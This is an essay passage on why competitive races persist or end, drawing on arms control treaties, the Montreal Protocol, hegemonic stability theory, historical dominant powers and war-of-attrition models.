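A government strong enough to end a trap can also make one group of competitors richer, and established companies often have the best lobbyists. American railways tried repeatedly in the nineteenth century to hold their cartels together by voluntary agreement, but could not. Some historians think the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways, did this for them. Other cartels have obtained tariffs or regulations that kept outsiders out of their markets.

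Temporary government help can have lasting effects on competition. Between 1933 and 1935, the US government let industries write roughly 700 codes of "fair competition" in return for better wages and rights for workers. The Supreme Court struck the system down, but Levenstein and Suslow cite evidence that steel companies learned to cooperate under the codes and kept doing so afterward.

A law also needs inspectors who can detect what competitors are doing. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators exposed the software in 2015, after university researchers measured emissions on real journeys. By then, about 11 million cars worldwide had it. The rules were strict and the penalties eventually cost the company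 billions of dollars, but for years the chance of detection was too low to deter it.

Finally, competitors can leave, as Norway's whalers did after their government banned whaling off its coasts. Shipowners don't have to move their ships, because they can register them in another country and come under much of its law instead. More than 70 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage is now registered outside the owner's country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registries, and a country that tightened its rules alone could expect to lose ships to them.

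## When do treaties stop a race between states?

States have no government above them to enforce treaties, so a treaty can stop a race only if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, and can see in time that the others are keeping it. Few arms races have met both conditions. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including terms that winners imposed on losers. That makes them only slightly more common than wars between states.

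In *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, Coe and Dalton estimate that from 1960 to 2008 preparing for war cost humanity at least three times as much as war itself, even though they chose methods that exaggerate the cost of war.

### How low a treaty can go

The threat behind most arms treaties is that if one side breaks the limits, the other will too. This threat is more credible than the fish farmers' threat, because a state whose rival is rearming wants to rearm anyway.

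Weapons differ from fish filters in one important way. A state that gets far enough ahead can attack, and its victim may never have the chance to retaliate. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, builds this into a simple model. In each period two states choose whether to build another unit of arms, and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many units as the defender. If both have *a* units and one builds another while the other does not, an attack still fails as long as

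a + 1 < ma, or a > 1 / (m − 1).

Suppose an attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to conquer its rival. If each state has one unit, a single extra unit is enough, but if each has two, an extra unit gives an advantage of only three to two, so both can safely stop at two. If an attacker needs three to one, both states can stop at one unit. If a 10 per cent advantage is enough, each state needs eleven.

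*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) presents a later version of the model in which arms also help a state get its way in disputes, so each state has a reason to build more than its safety requires. A treaty can save them that extra expense, but it cannot reduce arms so far that a state would gain from a sudden build-up.

Better verification lowers this floor. If a state can build *j* units before its rival reacts, each needs more than *j*/(*m* − 1) units. With *m* at 1.5, each state needs three units if the delay is long enough to build one, and nine if it is long enough to build four. The same reasoning suggests that the last nuclear weapons would be the hardest to give up, because ten secret warheads would matter far more against a country with none than against a country with a thousand.

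### When inspectors see too much

Rivals almost never give inspectors unlimited access, even if it would allow deeper cuts. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspection strong enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. An inspector looking for hidden missiles also learns where the permitted ones are and how well they are guarded.

Some invented numbers show how this can rule out a treaty that both sides would like. Suppose that secretly building missiles is worth 30 to a state if nobody notices, and that getting caught costs it 70. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*, cheating is worth on average

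30(1 − q) − 70q = 30 − 100q,

so *q* must be at least 30 per cent to deter it. Now suppose that a surprise attack would cost the inspecting state 20 if it knew nothing about the other's bases, but that what its inspectors learn adds 50*q* to the value of attacking. An attack is then worth 50*q* − 20, which is no better than peace as long as *q* is at most 40 per cent. Any level of inspection between 30 and 40 per cent will satisfy both sides.

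If the missiles are next to other military secrets, inspectors may learn twice as much, and an attack is worth 100*q* − 20, so the safe limit falls to 20 per cent. No level of inspection is now both strong enough and safe enough, so there is no treaty, although both states would prefer one to an arms race. A treaty is still possible if satellites or spies already see enough from outside, or if the states can design inspections that reveal less. Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

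Their most striking case is Iraq. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. That office was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

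Governments that intend to cheat also complain that inspectors are spies, so a public complaint is weak evidence that a government really fears spying. Coe and Vaynman have better evidence, including private records such as captured Iraqi tapes and British cabinet papers. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can usually block a treaty only because the other side has refused inspections strict enough to satisfy the hawks.

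### Battleships, then cruisers

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan began another expensive race in battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), finished or unfinished, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 kept most of this plan, stopped almost all new capital ship construction for ten years, and set a ceiling for each navy. The London treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller ships.

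| Country | Capital ships, 1922 treaty (tons) | Heavy cruisers, 1930 treaty (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 180,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 146,800 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 108,400 |
| France | 175,000 | Did not accept a limit |
| Italy | 175,000 | Did not accept a limit |

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. American codebreakers were reading its delegates' instructions, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for less. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen several of their bases in the western Pacific. As *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out, the limits on ships and bases together were meant to favour defence. In Fearon's model, a shift towards defence is a rise in *m*, which lets both sides feel safe with fewer ships.

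The treaty had no inspectors and little need for them, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. A country could expand its army or air force more quickly, by calling up trained conscripts or turning airliners into bombers. France wanted inspections before it would limit these forces. Britain refused, according to Coe and Vaynman, partly because its stocks of war material were so low that inspections would have shown France how little a British promise of protection was worth. Governments reached no agreement on land or air forces.

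The 1922 treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, but did not limit their number. The maximum soon became the standard size, and the navies competed in building cruisers instead of battleships. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, and the American, British and Japanese cruiser fleets had no limits until the London treaty of 1930.

The London treaty gave Japan better ratios in light cruisers and submarines than in battleships, but many Japanese naval officers still thought it a humiliation. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had accepted the treaty, and Hamaguchi died the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty's limit.

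*The Purposes of Arms Control* says that Japan and Germany cheated on their naval limits, while Coe and Dalton say that states generally kept the interwar naval treaties in peacetime. The disagreement is partly about scale. Some Japanese cruisers were well over their permitted weight, an excess that spies could easily miss, but Japan did not secretly build a battleship while the treaty was in force. Japan left the treaty openly once its leaders preferred an unlimited race to second place.

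### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and thought it could rely on nuclear ones, so it was willing to accept a treaty it could not verify.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected that the outbreak came from a weapons laboratory but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

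Inspection would have been difficult to arrange. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem of restraining a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The same fermenters can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a small laboratory is much easier to hide than a shipyard. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that inspectors would endanger military and commercial secrets and still fail to catch cheats. If that was right, no level of inspection could have met both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions.

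More than 180 countries now belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and none openly claims to have biological weapons. The treaty has probably helped keep these weapons illegitimate, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly developing them after it joined.

### Counting missiles from space

The United States and the Soviet Union began by limiting weapons activities that each could observe from outside the other's territory. Their 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions, which were the hardest to detect. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. By 1972, when the two countries signed SALT I, they could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and Coe and Vaynman think this is why the second attempt to limit missiles succeeded.

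SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, so missiles with several warheads kept both arsenals growing.

The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 were small and mobile, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have studied American stealth technology and radar. They then proposed regular access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting secrets. By 1991 the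 two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Vaynman adds a political explanation. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate, but one that has become unsure may risk an agreement if it can inspect closely. In 1987 American officials were arguing about whether Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, meant to cooperate, and Soviet advisers had noticed President Reagan's troubles at home. On this view, such uncertainty helped make the treaty possible. The timing fits, though other things were changing in the Soviet Union at the same time.

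The INF Treaty bound only two countries and covered only land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

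### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

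No formal talks had followed by December. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has consistently rejected three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two.

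Russia and the United States could both exceed the old limits without building new missiles, by loading stored warheads onto existing ones. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July that Washington had not announced an increase but was ready to use this reserve and to refit some bombers for nuclear weapons. Gatilov is an interested party, and *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) reports his claim for Russian state media, but the reserve does exist. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile. Without inspections, both governments may overestimate how many warheads the other has loaded.

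NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of earlier treaties, argues that the United States is reluctant to punish violations and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States did take five years to leave the INF Treaty after first publicly accusing Russia of violating it. Such reluctance is a serious weakness in a treaty that depends on retaliation, but a government that left a treaty over every small breach would lose limits that still benefited it.

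### Why nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol

Arms treaties often depend on only two or three countries. Protecting the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, required almost every country to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that kept using CFCs would still get most of the benefit of the others' restraint.

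In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains why treaties among many countries are usually weak. On the fish farmers' lake, 301 owners are the fewest who can gain from a pact to filter. Members of a pact that size stay in because it would collapse if any of them left. But if 302 sign, one can leave and earn $301 a month instead of $2, because the others still have a reason to continue. Without some other penalty for leaving, the pact shrinks to 301 members and 699 farms go on polluting.

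The Montreal Protocol of 1987 avoided this by banning trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later trade in products containing them. Suppose members of the filter pact likewise refuse to buy fish from outsiders, which costs each outsider $1 a month for every member. Staying out still saves an owner $299 a month, but once 300 owners have joined, it also costs $300. The remaining owners then want to join too, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game.

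The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to give up CFCs alone. Its ban on CFC trade with non-members was credible because members gained from enforcing it. The ban kept their manufacturers from losing business to factories in countries outside the treaty.

Poorer countries had less to gain and had done little to cause the problem. They got ten extra years to make the first cuts, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to cover their additional costs. China and India joined only after that agreement. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects.

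Substitutes made it cheaper to cut CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to be able to sell replacements and came to support international controls. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Such estimates depend heavily on the value given to lives saved far in the future, but the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, had almost no reason to cheat.

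Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have eliminated about 99 per cent of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs show up in air samples, so scientists could check compliance without entering military bases. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the finding became public.

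Even this treaty led to displacement. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed to reduce those as well.

An older treaty used similar methods on a smaller scale. By 1911 hunters had reduced the northern fur seals of the Pacific from perhaps two million or more to a few hundred thousand. Many hunted at sea, where they killed nursing mothers and lost the seals that sank. That year the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, agreed to ban hunting at sea and refuse imports of skins taken there. The United States and Russia, which owned the main breeding islands, gave Japan and Canada each 15 per cent of the skins from the hunt on land. The herd recovered to more than a million. Japan withdrew in 1941, but the four countries agreed on a new treaty in 1957.

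### What durable treaties had in common

The naval limits and New START lapsed openly, when a party no longer wanted the terms. Secret cheating defeated the purpose of the Biological Weapons Convention and helped to end the INF Treaty, but it did not end most of these agreements. Even when verification shows a government that its rival is complying, the government may still want a larger share than the treaty allows.

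Fixed ratios are particularly vulnerable to shifts in power, because they reflect each country's strength when it signed. Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American and British tonnage in capital ships in 1922 and rejected that ratio 12 years later. New START gave the United States and Russia equal limits, which satisfied Washington less as China's arsenal grew. The Montreal Protocol is easier to update. Its parties can speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds majority, and the decision binds even those who voted against it.

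Countries that stay outside a treaty also matter more in an arms race. A country that refused to join the Montreal Protocol lost trade, but one that stays out of a nuclear treaty can keep building weapons while its rivals hold back. The fur seal treaty could compensate the countries that gave up most, because the recovered herd produced enough skins to share. Rivals cannot share military superiority in this way, so arms treaties have worked best where they valued safety more than being ahead and could check the limits without making each other easier to attack.

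## Can one dominant power end the competition?

A dominant power can end a competition by removing its rivals, as the state of Qin did in ancient China, or by making them follow rules, as Alexander's King of the Lake would. Both methods have produced long periods of peace or restraint. But the chance to become dominant gives every competitor a reason to compete harder, and nobody can know in advance how the winner will behave or how long it will stay dominant.

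### Who pays to keep the rules?

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because no country stabilised the world economy. That required a country to keep buying other countries' goods, keep lending to them, and rescue banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States had the money but was unwilling to take over.

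Other scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, the idea that international cooperation depends on a dominant state. In Robert Gilpin's harsher version, set out in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), that state makes rules that suit itself and forces others to obey them. Enforcement grows more expensive while rivals catch up, and the order usually ends in a great war.

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes these "benevolent" and "coercive" strands and points out that both assume states cannot act together. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that policing a sea route costs 30 and is worth 100 to the countries that trade along it. A country with 40 per cent of the trade gets a benefit of 40, so it will pay for the patrols alone. If its share falls to 25 per cent, it will stop. But two countries with 25 per cent each could split the cost,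 each paying 15 for a benefit of 25. Neither can leave the other to pay, because the other would not pay for the patrols alone. A small group can therefore replace a hegemon, provided its members can see who is paying.

Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), accepts that cooperation is hard to organise but argues that it can outlast the hegemon that set it up. This is because institutions are easier to keep than to create, and they help governments see what the others are doing. The trade agreements that the United States sponsored after 1945, for example, kept expanding as the American share of the world economy shrank.

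Critics also questioned whether free trade is a public good at all, since countries can shut others out of their markets. Gowa reviews this objection in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*. The Montreal Protocol used the threat of trade exclusion to enforce its rules without a hegemon. The theory is also hard to test because it grew out of only two examples, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth.

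### Qin conquers its rivals and collapses

By the fourth century BC, seven large states were fighting over China. The minister Shang Yang reorganised Qin, the westernmost, for war. Farmers owed the state taxes and military service, and soldiers won promotion by bringing back enemy heads. The other six states could probably have stopped Qin together, and some of them allied against it several times. Qin broke up these alliances by bribing or threatening members one at a time. Each ally also had a reason to let the others do the fighting.

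Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered all six rival states. Its king, now the First Emperor, pulled down the walls between them, melted their weapons into bells and statues, and imposed one script and one set of weights. He died in 210 BC, and revolts broke out the next year. The dynasty had fallen by 206 BC, 15 years after its victory.

Historians have traditionally blamed Qin's fall on forced labour and savage punishments. Much of the evidence comes from Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later under the Han, the dynasty that replaced Qin, and had reason to stress Qin's cruelty. The Han emperors kept much of Qin's administration and, with one interruption, ruled for about four centuries. Unification therefore lasted far longer than Qin did, although claimants to the throne and regional kings still fought civil wars.

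### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan's lords fought each other for more than a century before Toyotomi Hideyoshi united the country in 1590. Tokugawa Ieyasu took power after Hideyoshi's death, became shogun (military ruler) in 1603, and destroyed the Toyotomi family in 1615. But the Tokugawa left most lords in control of their own domains. From 1635 the lords had to spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The journeys and the second household used money that might have paid for an army. After a rebellion in 1637–38, Japan had no serious war for more than two centuries.

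Noel Perrin, a professor of English, claimed in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese abandoned firearms during this peace and went back to swords. Kirkus Reviews treated this that year as history's only successful attempt to turn back the clock. The story appealed to people who hoped to abandon nuclear weapons in the same way.

Japanese historians reject the claim that Japan gave up guns, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. In 1588 Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials mostly enforced the rule against carrying swords, to set the warrior class apart. Peasants kept guns for hunting and for protecting crops. In 1687 peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. After the rebellion of 1637–38 one lord confiscated 324 guns, but his successor returned them.

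The peace came from control over how people used weapons. Hideyoshi settled boundary disputes between lords and had courts hear quarrels between villages. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in any village that used bows, spears or guns to fight over land or water. Villagers also had less need to arm themselves once their lords dealt with bandits. When peasants took guns to a protest, they generally fired them only as signals, and lords seldom shot at protesters. According to Enomoto, a lord who shot at them risked losing his legitimacy.

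The shogunate did restrict gunmaking, and with no rival to beat, it had little reason to improve its weapons. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steam warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate gave way and lost authority, and several lords bought modern weapons abroad. In 1868 forces led by Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains that had fought against Ieyasu in 1600, overthrew the last shogun. The Tokugawa had suppressed competition within Japan but could not control foreign powers. Within 40 years Japan had joined the wider competition and defeated China and Russia.

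### Britain's war on the slave trade

Any country that gave up the Atlantic slave trade alone lost business to those that continued. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, yet Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain spent much of the next sixty years trying to make other countries stop too.

Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) calls Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mainly from disease. The paper puts the economic cost at 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, although the items it lists add up to 1.95 per cent.

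| Source of loss | Share of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including goods supplied to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

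Enforcement made up less than 3 per cent of the total cost. Most of the cost came from Britain's restraint while its competitors carried on. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850.

Britain had the world's strongest navy, but in 1817 a British court ruled that the navy could not search foreign ships in peacetime without a treaty. Slave traders switched to the flags of countries that had not agreed to searches, often the United States, which did not agree until 1862. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on Britain's anti-slavery patrols. At their peak, around 1850, the patrols took up more than 14 per cent of the fleet. They captured about 1,600 ships in all and freed some 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly.

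A little arithmetic suggests why. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) cites an estimate that the patrols stopped about a tenth of the traffic to Brazil. It also quotes a maxim of British customs officials that nobody could suppress an illegal trade that paid more than 30 per cent. If patrols catch a share *q* of voyages and a captured trader loses everything, a trade with a 30 per cent profit breaks even when

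1.3 × (1 − q) = 1,

or when *q* is about 23 per cent. Catching one voyage in ten was not enough.

In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Within weeks Brazil's government moved to end the slave trade, which had almost disappeared by 1853. Kaufmann and Pape give British coercion most of the credit. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* objects that Brazil had banned the trade in 1831 to no effect, and that its government had only become strong enough to enforce a ban by 1850. Many planters were also deep in debt to the slave traders by then. British force probably determined when Brazil acted, but only Brazilian officials could keep the trade closed.

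Hegemonic stability theory does not explain why Britain persisted, since the campaign went against its material interests. Kaufmann and Pape attribute its persistence to domestic politics. Many Dissenters, Protestants outside the established Church, believed that God would punish Britain for slavery. Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters after 1832, and the two main parties were separated by only 4 to 16 per cent of the vote from 1835 to 1857, so neither could safely offend them. Gwee and Tan, who studied votes in Parliament on ending the patrols, put more weight on moral conviction. The two explanations are compatible, since close elections gave people with strong convictions more influence.

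A less committed or less evenly divided country might have given up. In 1850 the House of Commons voted by 232 to 154 to continue the campaign. The campaign also gave Britain reasons to extend its own power. In 1851 Britain installed a more cooperative ruler in Lagos, and ten years later it annexed the town. Still, as Keohane's argument would suggest, the ban on the trade outlasted British naval supremacy, because other governments had adopted it by then.

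### The four-year atomic monopoly

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That June Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the mines. The authority would have wide powers of inspection, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls worked, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should give up its bombs before the controls were set up.

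The order mattered because each plan would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Stalin might have refused any version, since Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb with the help of stolen designs.

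The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. The American monopoly ended in August 1949 with the first Soviet test. The monopoly had not given the United States enough power to stop a determined rival from building a bomb.

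### Keeping the bomb from friends and enemies

The United States had more success with weaker countries. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that the country has gone to extraordinary lengths to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. It has done so with both allies and adversaries, to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action, according to the summary published by the Rising Powers Initiative. The theory that nuclear weapons simply make their owners safe from attack failed to predict nonproliferation and other American policies, according to *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019).

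Alliances give the United States something to offer and something to threaten. Suppose a bomb of its own is worth 40 to an ally, and American protection is worth 100 if it is completely reliable. The ally thinks there is a probability *c* that the United States would really fight for it, and a probability *r* that building a bomb would cost it that protection. It will hold back if

100 × c × r > 40.

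With *c* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.6, the expected loss is 54 and the ally holds back. If *c* is only 0.3, the expected loss is 30 even when the ally is certain to lose protection, so no threat to withdraw it will work.

South Korea resembled the first case. In the mid-1970s the United States warned that a nuclear weapons programme would endanger the alliance, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. Taiwan, which also depended on American protection, shut down a reactor under American pressure in 1988. France was closer to the second case. President de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk New York to save Paris, and France had tested a nuclear bomb in 1960.

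Countries outside the alliances had less to lose, and China, India and North Korea all built nuclear weapons. American governments also eased their pressure on Pakistan in the 1980s because they needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine do. The United States was only partly responsible for this, since many countries never wanted the bomb and the Soviet Union also pressed its allies not to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty added inspections and a norm against new nuclear states. Keeping the number low also depends on countries believing they will be safe without the bomb. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it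 in 2014 and again in 2022.

### Racing to be the last competitor

The hope that one winner will end a race can make the race worse, a difficulty that also faces proposals for one country or company to win the AI race. Suppose that two rivals' chances of winning are proportional to what they spend, as in the halibut model. If the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*, together they will spend

(W − L) / 2.

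When first place is worth 60 and second place 40, the rivals spend 10 in total, and each can expect to end up with 45. If the winner takes all 100, they spend 50, and each can expect only 25. The prizes total 100 in both cases, but the prospect of dominance makes the rivals spend five times as much to win.

Besides costing money, a bid for dominance can provoke an attack, because a rival that expects to lose everything may strike before the leader is safe. In 227 BC, as Qin's armies approached, the crown prince of Yan sent an assassin to kill the king of Qin. The attempt failed and Qin invaded Yan. A contest for dominance also has a last round, so the prospect of future dealings no longer gives rivals a reason to hold back.

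In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme form of dominance a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could count, if everyone adopted it and it enforced itself effectively enough. A singleton need not control daily life, and could leave people to pursue very different goals.

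Bostrom thinks a good singleton could prevent arms races and solve other problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It might also prevent one group from using a technological lead to dominate everyone else. He considers it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. But trying to create one by force could be dangerous while other powers can resist, and trying to prevent one could also be dangerous in some situations.

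The greatest risk is that a singleton turns out badly. People in a badly run state can leave or copy a better-run neighbour, and stronger states may overtake it. None of this is possible under a singleton, which has no neighbours. Surveillance and other security technologies might also let it suppress every internal challenge, in which case Bostrom thinks it could last forever. The First Emperor's heirs had no such technology, and their subjects overthrew them within four years of his death.

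## Do competitors stop when they can no longer afford to go on?

Some competitors stop when the cost becomes too much, but usually after years of spending, and many shift the competition elsewhere or resume it once they recover. Germany fell behind Britain in battleships before 1914 and put its money into the army instead. Argentina and Chile stopped buying warships in 1902 but were ordering bigger ones within ten years. The Soviet Union gave up its contest with the United States in the late 1980s, though scholars still disagree about how much the cost contributed.

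### The war of attrition

Economists study this kind of ending with the war-of-attrition model, which *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) traces to biologists' work on conflict. Two rivals want a prize worth *V*, and each pays *c* a year until one gives up and the other takes the prize.

Suppose a rival gives up at a yearly rate *h*. Holding on a little longer is worth *hV* a year and costs *c*. If *hV* were larger than *c*, nobody would quit, and if it were smaller, nobody would stay. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both rivals behave alike, the two must be equal, so

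h = c / V.

Suppose the prize (*V*) is worth 100 and competing costs each rival 5 a year (*c*). Each rival then gives up at a rate of 5 per cent a year. The contest ends when either gives up, so it ends at a rate of 10 per cent a year and lasts ten years on average. On average, each side spends 50 for an even chance of winning 100, so its expected gain is zero.

In this model, about one contest in seven lasts more than 20 years, and by then even the winner has paid more than the prize is worth. Continuing can still be rational. As The Incidental Economist's *War of Attrition* explains, neither side can recover what it has already spent, so only future costs and the chance of winning matter. Those are the same in the twentieth year as in the first.

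These results assume that the rivals are identical and know it, that neither can run out of money, and that they cannot share the prize or fight over it. Suppose instead that one rival can pay for only eight years, and both know this. The richer one can be sure of winning a prize of 100 by holding out for eight years, at a cost of 40. The poorer one should therefore give up at once. A long contest is more likely when the rivals are evenly matched or unsure of each other's strength.

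Nalebuff and Riley (1985) point out that the expected gain is also no longer zero if rivals value the prize differently and each knows only its own valuation. If, for example, these values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100 and *c* stays at 5, then in the symmetric equilibrium a rival who values the prize at *v* gives up after *v*²/1,000 years. That is two and a half years for a value of 50, ten years for 100 and 40 years for 200. The average contest now lasts five years and each side can expect to gain 50, because the rival who values the prize less leaves first. But if both rivals value it highly, they may go on for decades.

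Other outcomes are possible even with the same numbers. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) show that when both sides have hidden information, the model generally has a continuum of equilibria, so it cannot by itself predict who will quit or when. Levin also considers the case where there is a small probability that a rival will never quit. An ordinary competitor then has a reason to pretend to be that kind of rival.

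### Britain and Germany at sea

Under navy laws passed in 1898 and 1900, Germany began building a fleet meant to be two thirds as strong as Britain's. The fleet's architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, expected it to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

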